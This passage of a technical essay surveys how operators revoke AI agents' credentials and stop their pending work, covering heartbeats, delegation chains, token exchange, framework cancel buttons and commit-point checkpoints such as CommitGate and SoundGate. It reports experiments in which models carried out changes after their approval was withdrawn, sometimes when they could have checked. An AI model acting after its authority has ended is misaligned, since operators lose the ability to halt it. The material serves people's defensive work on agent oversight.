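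How long to tolerate silence from an agent depends on what the system does when the limit passes. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting whether agents are running, declares an agent unreachable after 2.5 missed intervals, or 25 seconds with ten-second heartbeats. This allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. The protocol then only changes the agent's status and notifies observers, so a false alarm does little harm, whereas with Deochake's verifiers it would stop the work.

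Deochake offers three remedies. The simplest is a grace period, during which the verifier accepts heartbeats that are older than usual. If the grace period lasts g intervals, the bound becomes

W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε + g × Δh

A grace period of three intervals lets sub-agents survive another 30 seconds of silence. It also lets a sub-agent that should have stopped run for another 30 seconds, so the worst case rises from 40 seconds to 70.

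Alternatively, the parent can sign several heartbeats in advance and send them to its sub-agents as a buffer. In the simulation, a buffer of three heartbeats cut wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. But a sub-agent can keep using the buffer after the operator has stopped its parent, so this too can add 30 seconds. Deochake argues that a buffer doesn't weaken safety, because the operator can invalidate the stored heartbeats by replacing the heartbeat key. But verifiers would have to be told about the new key, and the scheme was meant to avoid such messages. An operator planning for a network failure should assume the longer window.

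The third remedy is to send each heartbeat by two routes. If each route loses 1% of messages, and the losses are independent, both routes lose the same heartbeat only once in 10,000. This adds no delay to a shutdown and only doubles the traffic, so it is the best remedy to try first. It doesn't help if the parent crashes, or if both routes depend on the same failed cable.

### Losing every power at once

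When a credential lapses, its holder can no longer do anything the credential allowed. Suppose the company stops the coding agent, and a sub-agent's credential lapses while it is halfway through updating a server. The sub-agent can't finish the update or restore the old version, so someone at the company has to repair the server by hand.

Deochake's scheme lets a parent withhold heartbeats from one sub-agent while the others continue. If all of that sub-agent's powers depend on the same heartbeat, the parent can't remove one and leave the rest. The operator needs separate credentials to do that. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours giving each agent a permanent identity record and adding short-lived authority with a narrow scope. The company could then let the payment permission lapse after a minute and mailbox access after an hour. Each extra credential has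 to be renewed separately, though, and a missed renewal can stop the agent by accident.

Separate lifetimes work only if somebody checks the credential each time the agent uses the power. Zhu and Wang add that the time limit must also cover derived credentials and any work a service has already accepted. If a payment permission expires after one minute, a transfer the agent scheduled for next week will still go through unless the bank checks the permission again before sending the money.

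## Authority passed on to sub-agents and other services

An agent can often use one credential to obtain others. The coding agent does this when it sets up its sub-agents, and a sub-agent can do the same for an outside service. Revoking the original credential doesn't necessarily stop the credentials derived from it from working. Some issuers revoke them all together, while others treat each one separately.

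Suppose the sub-agent that runs tests (the test agent) uses an outside testing service and gives it a token to read the company's code. The sub-agent that updates software packages (the package agent) works alone. The company's authority then passes along two chains:

- company → main agent → test agent → testing service
- company → main agent → package agent

Each arrow represents a grant of authority. If the company withdraws its grant to the main agent, it presumably wants everything further along both chains to stop. If the main agent withdraws its grant to the test agent, the testing service should stop too, but the package agent should keep running. If the test agent has finished with the testing service, only that service should lose its token.

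The code host can't make these distinctions unless the tokens record where they came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that this information can get lost, so that a sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software running it but not the user it works for. If that user's authority ends, the tool's owner may not realise that the sub-agent's should end too.

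### Eight kinds of revocation

Database designers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because database users could pass permissions to each other. *Revocations—A Classification* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies the revocation methods in use. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of why one method isn't enough. An employee who moves to another job should lose a permission, but the colleagues she gave it to should probably keep it. If she abused the permission, it makes sense to take it from them too.

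The classification has three dimensions with two options each, which makes eight kinds of revocation.

The first dimension is propagation. A global revocation also affects anyone who got the permission from the party losing it, while a local revocation affects only that party. Every grant must still trace back to the resource's owner, so a local revocation has to replace the grants that party made. If the main agent locally revokes the test agent's permission, the system replaces the test agent's grant to the testing service with an identical one from the main agent. A global revocation deletes that grant without replacing it, then does the same to any grants further down the chain that no longer trace back to the owner.

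Dominance is whether a revocation also removes grants made by others. Suppose the main agent and the package agent have both given the test agent the same permission, and the package agent's authority to grant it came from the main agent. A weak revocation by the main agent removes only the main agent's own grant, so the test agent keeps the permission. A strong revocation also removes the package agent's grant, because the package agent's authority depends on the main agent. It doesn't remove grants from anyone whose authority is independent of the main agent.

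Resilience is whether the system deletes a grant or only blocks it. A block is easier to undo. Microsoft's Entra, which creates agents from a template called a blueprint, offers both options for them. According to Microsoft, disabling a blueprint or its agents stops them from logging in but keeps their records, while deletion becomes permanent after 30 days. An operator who is still investigating strange behaviour would do better to disable the agent first.

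If someone has taken over the main agent, a strong global revocation is the safest choice, because any authority that agent passed on is suspect. Khan and Syed (*Agent-ZTA*, 2026) warn that credentials further down the chain can stay valid after the takeover. They propose restricting the affected branch as soon as the system receives a warning, and refusing requests when required security information is missing. Their paper sets out rules and worked examples but doesn't test them in a running system.

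### A sub-agent with two grantors

Suppose the company also runs a release agent, which prepares new versions for customers and uses the same test agent. The main agent has allowed the test agent to read and change the code, while the release agent has allowed it only to read the code. The test agent has passed both permissions to the testing service so that the service can correct faulty tests.

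The company then withdraws the main agent's grant to the test agent. The release agent's grant still stands, so the test agent and the testing service should both lose permission to change the code but keep permission to read it.

A cascade that revokes the test agent and everything below it removes too much authority, because the release agent can no longer get its code tested. But a local revocation still lets the testing service change the code.

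The solution is to consider each permission separately. The testing service could change the code only through a chain of grants that included the main agent's, so that permission must be revoked. Another chain, through the release agent, still allows it to read the code. In Hagström and colleagues' terms, the company needs a weak global revocation. The testing service also needs a separate token for each permission, because the code host can't revoke only one of the permissions in a signed token that carries both.

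### What token exchange leaves open

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) is the main standard for obtaining a derived credential. A program sends a token to an issuer and gets back a new one, often with fewer permissions or for a different service. If the program also sends a second token to identify itself, the new token can identify both the user and the program acting for them, so the receiving service can tell them apart.

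The standard describes the exchange as "a one-time event" that "does not create a tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. It adds that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but that doing so depends on the particular system.

Suppose the test agent exchanges its token at 10:05 for a one-hour token for the testing service, and the company revokes the test agent's token at 10:10. If the issuer doesn't extend the revocation to the testing service's token, that token can work until 11:05. The issuer may also have supplied a refresh token, which the standard allows when a program needs access after the original credential has stopped being valid. Refresh tokens are useful for overnight jobs but make it harder to cut off an agent. An issuer can limit the problem by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from.

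A related standard will make token exchange between organisations easier. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program can exchange a token at its own issuer and use the result to get an access token from another organisation's issuer. By August 2026, the draft had passed its reviews and was waiting for publication. An operator whose agents use such chains should ask each issuer what happens to derived tokens after a revocation.

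### Tokens that fall with their parent

HashiCorp's Vault stores secrets and issues credentials. By default, when a program uses its Vault token to create another, the new token becomes its child. According to HashiCorp's *Tokens*, revoking a parent also revokes all its descendants and their leases, which are temporary credentials such as a database password. Otherwise, someone could escape revocation by continually creating child tokens.

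Vault also has orphan tokens, which have no parent and so stay valid when the token that created them is revoked. Using a token to create an orphan requires special permission, which an operator shouldn't give to an agent without a good reason. A program that logs in through another method, such as a GitHub account, also gets an orphan token. If the test agent logs in for itself, revoking the main agent's token won't stop it. But an administrator can revoke all tokens that came from a particular login method at once, according to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*.

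Vault's design handles the case of two grantors fairly well. The test agent would have one token from the main agent and another from the release agent. Revoking the main agent's grant would remove only the first token and any tokens the test agent had created with it. If the testing service's permission to read came from the first token, the service would lose that permission until the test agent created a replacement from its other token. This short interruption is usually better than leaving access in place by mistake.

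In other deployed systems, revocation cascades through agents instead of tokens. According to Microsoft, agents in Entra have no credentials of their own and rely on their blueprint to get tokens. Deleting the blueprint also deletes every agent created from it, though access tokens already in use may keep working until they expire, as with other Entra accounts. *xChk* (2026) describes a production system in which deleting an agent revokes all its descendants and their keys. If a company registered a shared test agent under its main agent in such a system, deleting the main agent would also revoke the test agent, and the release agent could no longer use it.

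These cascades can reach only credentials that the system has recorded. Even then, Zhu and Wang note that a cascade can miss a message that a sub-agent has already handed to another system.

### Tokens created offline

In some designs, the issuer doesn't know which derived tokens exist. South describes two token formats, macaroons and biscuits, that let a holder create a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. The main agent could take a token that allows code changes and give the test agent a read-only version. Creating copies this way is fast and works when the issuer is down. With token exchange, the issuer handles every request, which takes longer but makes revocation simpler.

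South was referring mainly to these offline chains when calling revocation "largely unsolved". If a user revokes the main agent's access, no clear mechanism immediately propagates the revocation through a chain of tokens that other agents may already have passed on. South hopes that Shared Signals will help, along with OpenID Provider Commands, an emerging protocol that lets an identity provider send a service a command to end an account's session. Both can notify a service, but the service still has to work out which tokens depended on the revoked access.

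A service can make a revocation apply to derived tokens by checking the whole chain of grants whenever someone presents a token. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes that the verifier start with the latest grant and work back to the original, checking each grant's signature and whether it has been revoked, without relying on earlier results. Revoking any grant then invalidates every token derived from it, even if nobody has a list of those tokens.

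But each additional grant adds a check that can fail. If each check has an independent 1% chance of getting no answer, a verifier that hard-fails would refuse about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴) of legitimate requests that rely on a chain of four grants.

Authority also has to be checked when the agent acts. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that create modified copies of themselves. If an operator revokes the original while one of its copies is offline, a later descendant may still present a stored grant. Zhu and Wang's design checks the descendant's ancestry before each protected action. A descendant of a revoked agent can continue only if it gets a new grant from a source that doesn't depend on the revoked agent.

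### Limiting the number of uses

Because revocation can be late, South also proposes limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, as Parakhin does with the 50-use limit. Such a limit can allow fewer unauthorised calls than even a fairly quick revocation notice. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent making 100 calls per time step made 500 unauthorised calls during the five steps the notice took to arrive.

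Parakhin's limit applies to each credential separately, so the total number of calls across a chain of agents can be much higher. If the main agent and its two sub-agents each have 50 uses, they can make 150 calls between them. If the main agent can keep creating sub-agents with 50 uses each, there is no overall limit.

Vault already avoids this problem by not letting use-limited tokens create child tokens. That restriction is sensible for a simple task, but it doesn't work for an agent that has to delegate. Zhu and Wang suggest dividing the remaining allowance instead. If an agent that can spend 100 units splits into two, giving each copy the same limit would let them spend 200 in total. In Zhu and Wang's design, the copies share what is left of the original 100.

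Limiting how many times a token can be used requires a service to count the uses. Vault can lower the remaining number each time it receives a request. But if an agent can use the same 50-use token at two services that don't share their counts, it may get 50 uses at each.

### Revoking one grant among several

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a way to calculate exactly which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a grant. In their model, an agent has a permission if at least one unbroken chain of valid grants connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the company. Let G be all the grants for that permission, and let reach(G) be the agents they connect to the starting point. If someone withdraws grant e, then:

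agents that lose the permission = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

In the example with two grantors, the test agent and the testing service both lose permission to change code when the main agent's grant is withdrawn, because they had it only through that grant. Nobody loses permission to read, because the test agent and the testing service still have it through the release agent.

This is standard graph theory. VERA's main contribution is a set of signed records that let a service check the result without contacting a central authority. The organisation that runs the grantor signs each grant, and the organisation that runs the recipient signs a list of the grants it has accepted. If someone leaves out a valid grant to make an agent look disconnected, the service can use the list to detect the omission.

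To test the system, the researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one grantor. They then simulated withdrawing 1,960 individual grants. Revoking the recipient and everything below it gave the right result in only 35.7% of cases. Limiting this to one organisation's agents gave the right result in 49%, but missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation. VERA was always right, but its formula defines the right answer, so this only confirms that the software works.

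The percentages also depend on the workflows the researchers chose. They found some evidence that shared agents are common in practice. In 31 of the 47 graphs they extracted from public LangGraph applications, at least one step could follow more than one other step. But such a step doesn't necessarily get authority from more than one of them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang also identified an easy mistake to make in an emergency. Suppose the company withdraws the main agent's and the release agent's grants to the test agent at the same time. If the system checks each withdrawal separately, the other grant will still support the test agent, so the system will revoke nothing. In about 21% of cases on randomly generated graphs with many shared agents, this mistake left at least one agent with authority it should have lost. The system has to remove all the withdrawn grants before it calculates which agents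 are still connected.

VERA works only if the records are complete and organisations don't sign contradictory ones. It also treats one valid chain as enough, so a payment that needs two approvals would require a different formula. The researchers built only a prototype, which relies on other systems to deliver revocation notices. A service can therefore use VERA to identify which agents to refuse only after it has learned of the revocation.

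### How much history to keep

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a list of current permissions isn't enough to work out the effect of a revocation. Suppose that in one case the company has authorised the main agent, which has authorised the test agent. In a second case, the company has also authorised the test agent directly. Each agent's current permissions are the same in both cases. But if the company revokes its grant to the main agent, the test agent should stop in the first case and continue in the second.

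The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Suppose the company authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent N. The company or earlier agents could also have authorised later agents directly. These extra grants don't change who has access now, but any of them could affect who keeps it after a revocation. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, each of which may or may not have been made. With ten agents, there are 45 possible extra grants, so 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different histories could produce the same list of permissions.

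If nobody ever revoked anything, a system would need only one bit per agent to record who has a permission. With revocation, it needs about N² bits, because each of the N agents could have a grant from the company or from any of the other N − 1 agents. For 1,000 agents, that is an increase from 1,000 bits to a million, which is still only 125 kB, so storage is unlikely to be the main problem. Recording every grant is probably harder, especially when outside services can make their own.

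A system can save space by allowing each agent only one grantor. The space needed then grows roughly in proportion to N log N, but the system can't represent the test agent's two grantors.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could keep track of grants on their own. Each test used a pair of histories that led to opposite answers after the same revocation, and a model had to get both right. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right. With a short summary, it failed on all 32, because the two histories in each pair had identical summaries and no model could have told them apart.

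In another test, two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, had to update their own notes as grants and revocations arrived. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right using its notes and 94 using an accurate record of the grants. Gemma 4 got 61 right using its notes and 88 using the accurate record. Stronger models would probably keep better notes, but ordinary software can keep an exact record, so an operator doesn't need to rely on a model's notes.

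The researchers then compared two ways of handling Qwen's decisions. In one, the system carried out whatever Qwen proposed, including eight unauthorised actions. In the other, a program outside the model checked each proposal against a trusted record of grants and blocked all eight unauthorised actions that Qwen proposed. The tests used artificial histories with a complete record, which a company may not have once its agents pass authority to outside services.

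## Work that continues after access is withdrawn

A complete record of grants shows who should lose access after a revocation, but it doesn't show what those agents have already started. Suppose that shortly before 14:00 the coding agent does the following:

- It writes an email to a customer and asks the mail provider to send it at 14:30.
- It sets up a job at the cloud provider that deletes unused test servers every night.
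- It orders a software service, which the bank will pay for when the seller confirms the order.
- It starts a tool on the company's own machine that uploads a new version of the code.

At 14:00 the company revokes all of the agent's credentials, and the revocation reaches every verifier immediately. All four actions may still happen. The mail provider checked the agent's token when it accepted the email, and it may not check again at 14:30. The nightly job could keep running for months.

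Revoking an agent's credential reliably stops in-flight work only if someone or something checks the agent's authority at the commit point, the last moment at which a system can hold the action back. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the examples of handing an email over for delivery and sending the request that takes a payment. If the last check comes earlier, revocation doesn't affect work that has already passed it, however short the exposure window is for new requests.

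An operator's options also depend on how far a task has progressed. According to Zhu and Wang, an operator can often discard a task that an agent has only proposed. Once a service has accepted the task, it may be in a queue that survives a restart. A running task may have passed credentials to other programs, and a nearly finished one may reach its commit point before the order to stop arrives.

### Cancelling a task is a request

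Two common agent protocols let a program ask to cancel a long task: MCP, which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to give each other tasks. Zhu and Wang point out that neither guarantees the work will stop. In MCP's draft rules for long-running tasks, cancellation changes the task's recorded state, but the systems involved may take a while to reflect the change. A2A requires only an attempt to cancel.

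This design is reasonable because a remote task may have passed its commit point before the request arrives, and after that no protocol can guarantee stopping it. But an operator who sees "cancelled" knows only that the other side received the request or changed its record of the task. The task's sub-agents, queued messages and half-finished payments may still be active.

### Stop buttons in agent frameworks

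An operator might expect more control over an agent that runs on the operator's own machine. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and includes controls for cancelling a run, setting a time limit or waiting for human approval. Khan tested these controls in six open-source frameworks, five for Python and one for JavaScript.

The tests examined what the framework does with an action after a language model has requested it, so they didn't use a model. Khan wrote small programs that logged an action when it took effect, and decided in advance what would count as a failure. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

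| Framework | Tool on a worker thread acted after cancellation | Asynchronous tool acted after cancellation | Action happened twice after a pause | Action happened after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No result | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | No | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | No result | No result | No, but the timeout was reported late |
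| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all five Python frameworks, a tool on a worker thread could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. A worker thread runs alongside the main program, and Python has no safe way to interrupt it from outside. Cancelling the run makes the main program stop waiting for the tool, but the tool keeps running. An asynchronous tool regularly hands control back to the main program, which can then stop it. The three Python frameworks that Khan tested with asynchronous tools all cancelled them cleanly. In JavaScript, even an asynchronous tool kept running after the run was cancelled.

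An operator pressing the stop button probably doesn't know which kind of tool is running. Normally only the action already in progress finishes, which limits the damage, but that action could be a large payment.

The OpenAI Agents SDK didn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, so a developer would discover the problem before using the agent. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and its action had taken effect. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan tested the usual way of adding one in Python.

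Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long tasks that survive crashes. Temporal keeps a record of completed steps, so it didn't repeat an action after a restart. Temporal delivers a cancellation to a task only when the task sends a regular signal that it is still running. A task that sent the signal stopped in time, but the same task without the signal acted after the cancellation. Temporal's documentation explains this, so a developer can avoid the problem by adding the signal.

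These failures also happen outside tests. Khan found 13 public reports of failures in the frameworks' controls, including one about a LlamaIndex workflow that kept running until it finished, even though its run had ended. The reports can't show how common the problem is, because many users would never notice a late action.

### Actions that don't wait for approval

Five of the six frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, Khan found that the pause held back one action while another from the same step went ahead. If the person then said no, it was too late to stop the other action. CrewAI, the sixth, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

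The gap matters only if a model requests several actions at once. Khan tested how often this happens in ordinary work by running GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 431 turns with tool use, 71 sets of requests included an action needing approval, and none of these sets also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two important changes together in 9 of its 52 sets, while Claude never did.

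By contrast, in five tasks that each needed two independent changes, such as releasing software and notifying people about it, GPT-4o requested both changes in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose those tasks because they had two steps, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in general. But such tasks aren't unusual, since 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks need at least two important changes.

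In another experiment, four models worked on three tasks chosen because models had triggered the gap on them before. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The share ranged from none for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o. It depended on how often each model grouped its requests in the relevant way, because the framework let the action through whenever one did. GPT-4o is an old model, and an operator can't assume that a newer one groups its requests the same way.

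### Approvals that no longer apply

An approval can also become invalid after someone gives it but before the agent acts on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about this kind of problem in the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The vendors have fixed all the reported flaws.

In 12 cases, the approval didn't match what the product did. For example, an approval for one computer also worked on another. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed. In one of these, an action was waiting in a queue when the operator tightened the rules, and it still ran under the old approval.

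Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, which may reflect how thoroughly people have examined that product as much as its quality. The advisories can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they include only problems that somebody found and a vendor published.

Agents could avoid some of these mistakes if they knew their authority had changed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved preparing and then making a change, such as updating a ticket. The instructions let the agent make the change only while its approval, and the conditions for that approval, still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. In some runs the agent got no signal, in others it got a notice along with the result of its preparation, and in the rest it had a tool for checking the current status.

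The table shows how many runs ended with the task completed through an unauthorised change, when nothing outside the model blocked it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
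| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised changes by GPT, Fable and Sonnet. Without one, every model usually made them. In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent had no way to discover that its authority had been withdrawn, so continuing was not careless. In the other 14, it could have found out by rereading the relevant record, but GPT still made the unauthorised change in eight and Sonnet in nine.

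The status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. An operator who wants an agent to respect a withdrawal should send it a notice instead of relying on it to check the status.

But a notice only helps if it arrives before the agent requests the action. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had requested the change at the same time as the preparation, so the notice came too late. Santos-Grueiro found the same limit with LangChain, another agent framework, when the facts changed after the model's request but before the framework carried it out. The model had no turn in between to reconsider, and all 28 unauthorised changes went through, including those requested by the strongest models.

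### Checking authority at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change should check the agent's authority in the same indivisible step as the change. Otherwise someone could withdraw the approval between the check and the change. For each action, the service needs one complete justification: a valid approval for exactly this action, current facts, any earlier steps finished, and a task that nobody has cancelled.

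A service can wrongly allow a change if it checks each part of the justification separately. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still active and version 8 is current, so a service that checks only for an active approval and a current version would allow the change, even though no active approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, requires every part of the justification to belong to the same approval.

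This is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change. CommitGate then has the approval service issue a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the other service uses it up when it makes the change. If someone withdraws the approval after that, the reservation still works until it expires. With a lifetime of τ, and clocks that are each within ε of the true time, the delay is limited to

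time from issue to use ≤ τ + 2ε

If the reservation lasts one second and the clocks are accurate to 10 milliseconds, the agent can act for at most 1.02 seconds after the withdrawal. A shorter reservation reduces this time but is more likely to expire before the agent can use it. In a test with 16 programs making changes to separate records, about 96% of changes succeeded when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, and nearly all succeeded at 300 milliseconds. CommitGate's extra checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

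An agent can continue a task after one step is refused. In a test with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission to publish to the live system without telling the agent. When the service checked only that the code was in the expected state, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the permission, none of them could publish there, but in 11 of those 12 runs the agent then published to a separate test system, which it had separate permission and instructions to use.

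### Permissions that end with the subtask

The company can also end each permission when the agent no longer needs it, so that there is less to withdraw in an emergency. Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied this in *Lingering Authority* using Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools.

Suppose an agent is adding a timeout setting to one file and finds that it must also change a second. It requests access from Portico, which grants it if the task's rules allow. The agent gets a temporary reference, called a handle, that works only for that file and that kind of action. When the tests pass, Portico removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and refuses any later attempt to use it. The agent may still remember the file's name, but that doesn't give it access. Nor can the agent extend its access by saying that the subtask is unfinished, because Portico uses trusted events,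 such as test results from a program it started itself, to determine when access ends.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to use the old permission, Portico refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten.

That result follows almost directly from the design, since the two versions differed only in whether they withdrew permissions. It confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice. The effect on task completion is more informative. In a larger set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permitted tools and files. Some failures happened because the rules were too narrow or didn't let the agent request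 what it needed. In tests on real software projects, some permissions also ended too early.

Portico handled one request at a time in these tests, so no tool call was still running when a permission closed. Santos-Grueiro notes that a system with parallel calls would have to finish any running call before closing the permission, or check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect. Otherwise, closing a permission stops only new requests.

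### Stopping work across several services

To stop an agent completely, a company has to deal with work at several services, which may also be sending messages to each other. Zhu and Wang designed a procedure for this, which they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the source of the authority, such as the company's grant to the main agent. Quiescence means nothing can take effect under that authority any more, even if the agent's programs are still running.

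Suppose the company's grant to the main agent is number 7. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Cut the source.** The company permanently records that grant 7 has ended. From then on, nobody can use it to create new credentials or pass on authority. The same record lists every service involved and every message that was in transit under grant 7.
2. **Fence each service.** When a service learns of the cut, it installs a fence at its commit point. The fence refuses any action that depends on grant 7.
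3. **Account for earlier work.** Each service reports what it accepted under grant 7 before installing the fence, and what happened to each message on the list.
4. **Give a verdict.** A separate program examines the reports and answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

The cut doesn't stop everything at once. If the company makes it at 14:00:00 and the bank installs its fence at 14:00:04, a payment the bank accepts at 14:00:02 still goes through, and the bank has to report it. A payment that reaches the bank at 14:00:05 fails. The order of events in the bank's records decides each case, so the company's clock and the bank's don't have to agree. As with any revocation, the company has to wait for the slowest service.

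The third step is necessary because a message can be in transit when the company checks the services. Suppose the mail provider sends a message to the code host and then reports that it has no work left. The code host hasn't received the message yet, so it also reports that it has no work. Both reports are true, but the message can still start a new task when it arrives.

Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier and require

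messages sent before the cut = messages on the frozen list = messages with a known outcome

A message can have one of three outcomes: the receiving service accepted it, the service's fence refused it, or it expired. The program compares identifiers as well as totals because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel each other out in the totals.

Some work may also have another source of authority, such as the release agent's grant in the example with two grantors. Unlike a cascading revocation, Zhu and Wang's procedure lets this work continue if the system switches it to the release agent's current grant in a single step. The work must stay exactly the same, so the test agent can't use the switch to gain wider access.

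The program returns "not stopped" if it finds any task that could still act under grant 7, whatever else is missing. If it finds no such task but a report is missing or contradictory, it returns "cannot tell". It returns "stopped" only when every service has a fence and has accounted for all its earlier work. It never treats a long silence as evidence that a service has stopped.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on a single computer with simulated services. In each comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The action still took effect in both cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the one case where it cut off the source of authority without installing a fence. When the controller cut off the source and installed a fence, the service refused the action in both cases. The test was small, but it shows that cutting off the source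 wasn't enough without a check where the action took effect. Nobody has yet shown that outside companies would install such fences or how long that would take.

### Why an opaque service can't be certified as stopped

Some services don't let an operator list unfinished work or install a fence. Zhu and Wang prove that no procedure can reliably determine whether such a service has stopped. They call a service like this opaque, and their proof compares two possible worlds:

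- In world A, the service has no work left from the agent.
- In world B, the service has one delayed task that can still act under the old authority.

The service reveals nothing about the task, so the operator sees the same evidence in both worlds. Any program that examines this evidence must therefore give the same answer in both. If it answers "stopped", it is wrong in world B. If it doesn't, it misses that the service has stopped in world A. The program can't be both sound (never answering "stopped" wrongly) and complete (always answering "stopped" when the service has stopped).

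Guessing doesn't help either. If the program answers "stopped" with probability p, it is wrong in world B with probability p and fails to give the correct answer in world A with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. An operator who wants to avoid false assurances has to accept "cannot tell" as the answer for this service, even if nothing is left there.

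The argument resembles the proof in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. In that proof, however, an operator could get the missing evidence from the gateways, whereas an opaque service provides no such evidence.

Many opaque services probably do stop acting on earlier requests after a revocation, which is consistent with the proof. The proof also doesn't apply if the service offers even one suitable guarantee. For example, if the mail provider reliably deletes all scheduled messages after 24 hours, the company can wait a day and then know that none are left. Without such a guarantee, waiting doesn't help, because the delayed task in world B could run at any time.

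### Every action has to pass a checkpoint

All these repairs work only if every action must pass a checkpoint that can still refuse it just before it takes effect. Security engineers call this complete mediation. CommitGate and Portico can't stop an action that bypasses the checkpoint, and Zhu and Wang's verdict can be wrong if the company leaves a service off its list.

Khan argues that a framework running several actions in parallel has only three options while a person decides whether to approve one of them. It can hold back all the other actions, let some of them through, or send each one to a checkpoint that takes the pending decision into account. Khan built a checkpoint, SoundGate, because this option keeps harmless work moving. SoundGate runs outside the framework because the framework's own scheduling caused the failures.

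After an operator cancels a run, SoundGate blocks every later action from that run. The worker thread may keep computing, but its actions never take effect. SoundGate prevented all the failures that Khan measured in the six frameworks, and no action got through during a pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each change. Tools that use SoundGate fail when it is down, so the agent can't act during an outage.

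The simplest way to use SoundGate is to have each tool request permission from it. If a developer forgets to add this request to a tool, that tool bypasses SoundGate and nobody may notice. Khan therefore also configured the operating system to block all network connections except the one to SoundGate. A tool without the request then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect elsewhere, which alerts the developer to the omission. Files and other channels within the same machine need separate restrictions.

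A checkpoint on the company's machine would stop the coding agent's unfinished upload if the tool hadn't yet received permission to send it. It wouldn't stop the scheduled email, the nightly job or the pending payment, because those no longer pass through the company's machine. The mail provider, cloud provider and bank would each need its own checkpoint. If they don't have one, the company has to find the remaining work and cancel it through its own accounts before it takes effect.

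## Finding what to revoke and deciding to revoke it

Before a company can cancel an agent's leftover work or revoke a credential, somebody there has to know it exists. The formula for the exposure window starts when someone decides to revoke, so it leaves out any delay before that decision. In several well-documented incidents, that delay lasted days, weeks or longer, because nobody knew what access existed or nobody wanted the outage that removing it would cause.

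### Heartbleed

After Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed websites' private keys, every affected owner had to update the server software, replace the certificate and its key, and revoke the old certificate. Netcraft pointed out that most owners couldn't tell from their server logs whether anyone had stolen the key, so they had to assume someone had. If an owner didn't revoke the old certificate, any stolen key remained usable until that certificate expired, possibly years later.

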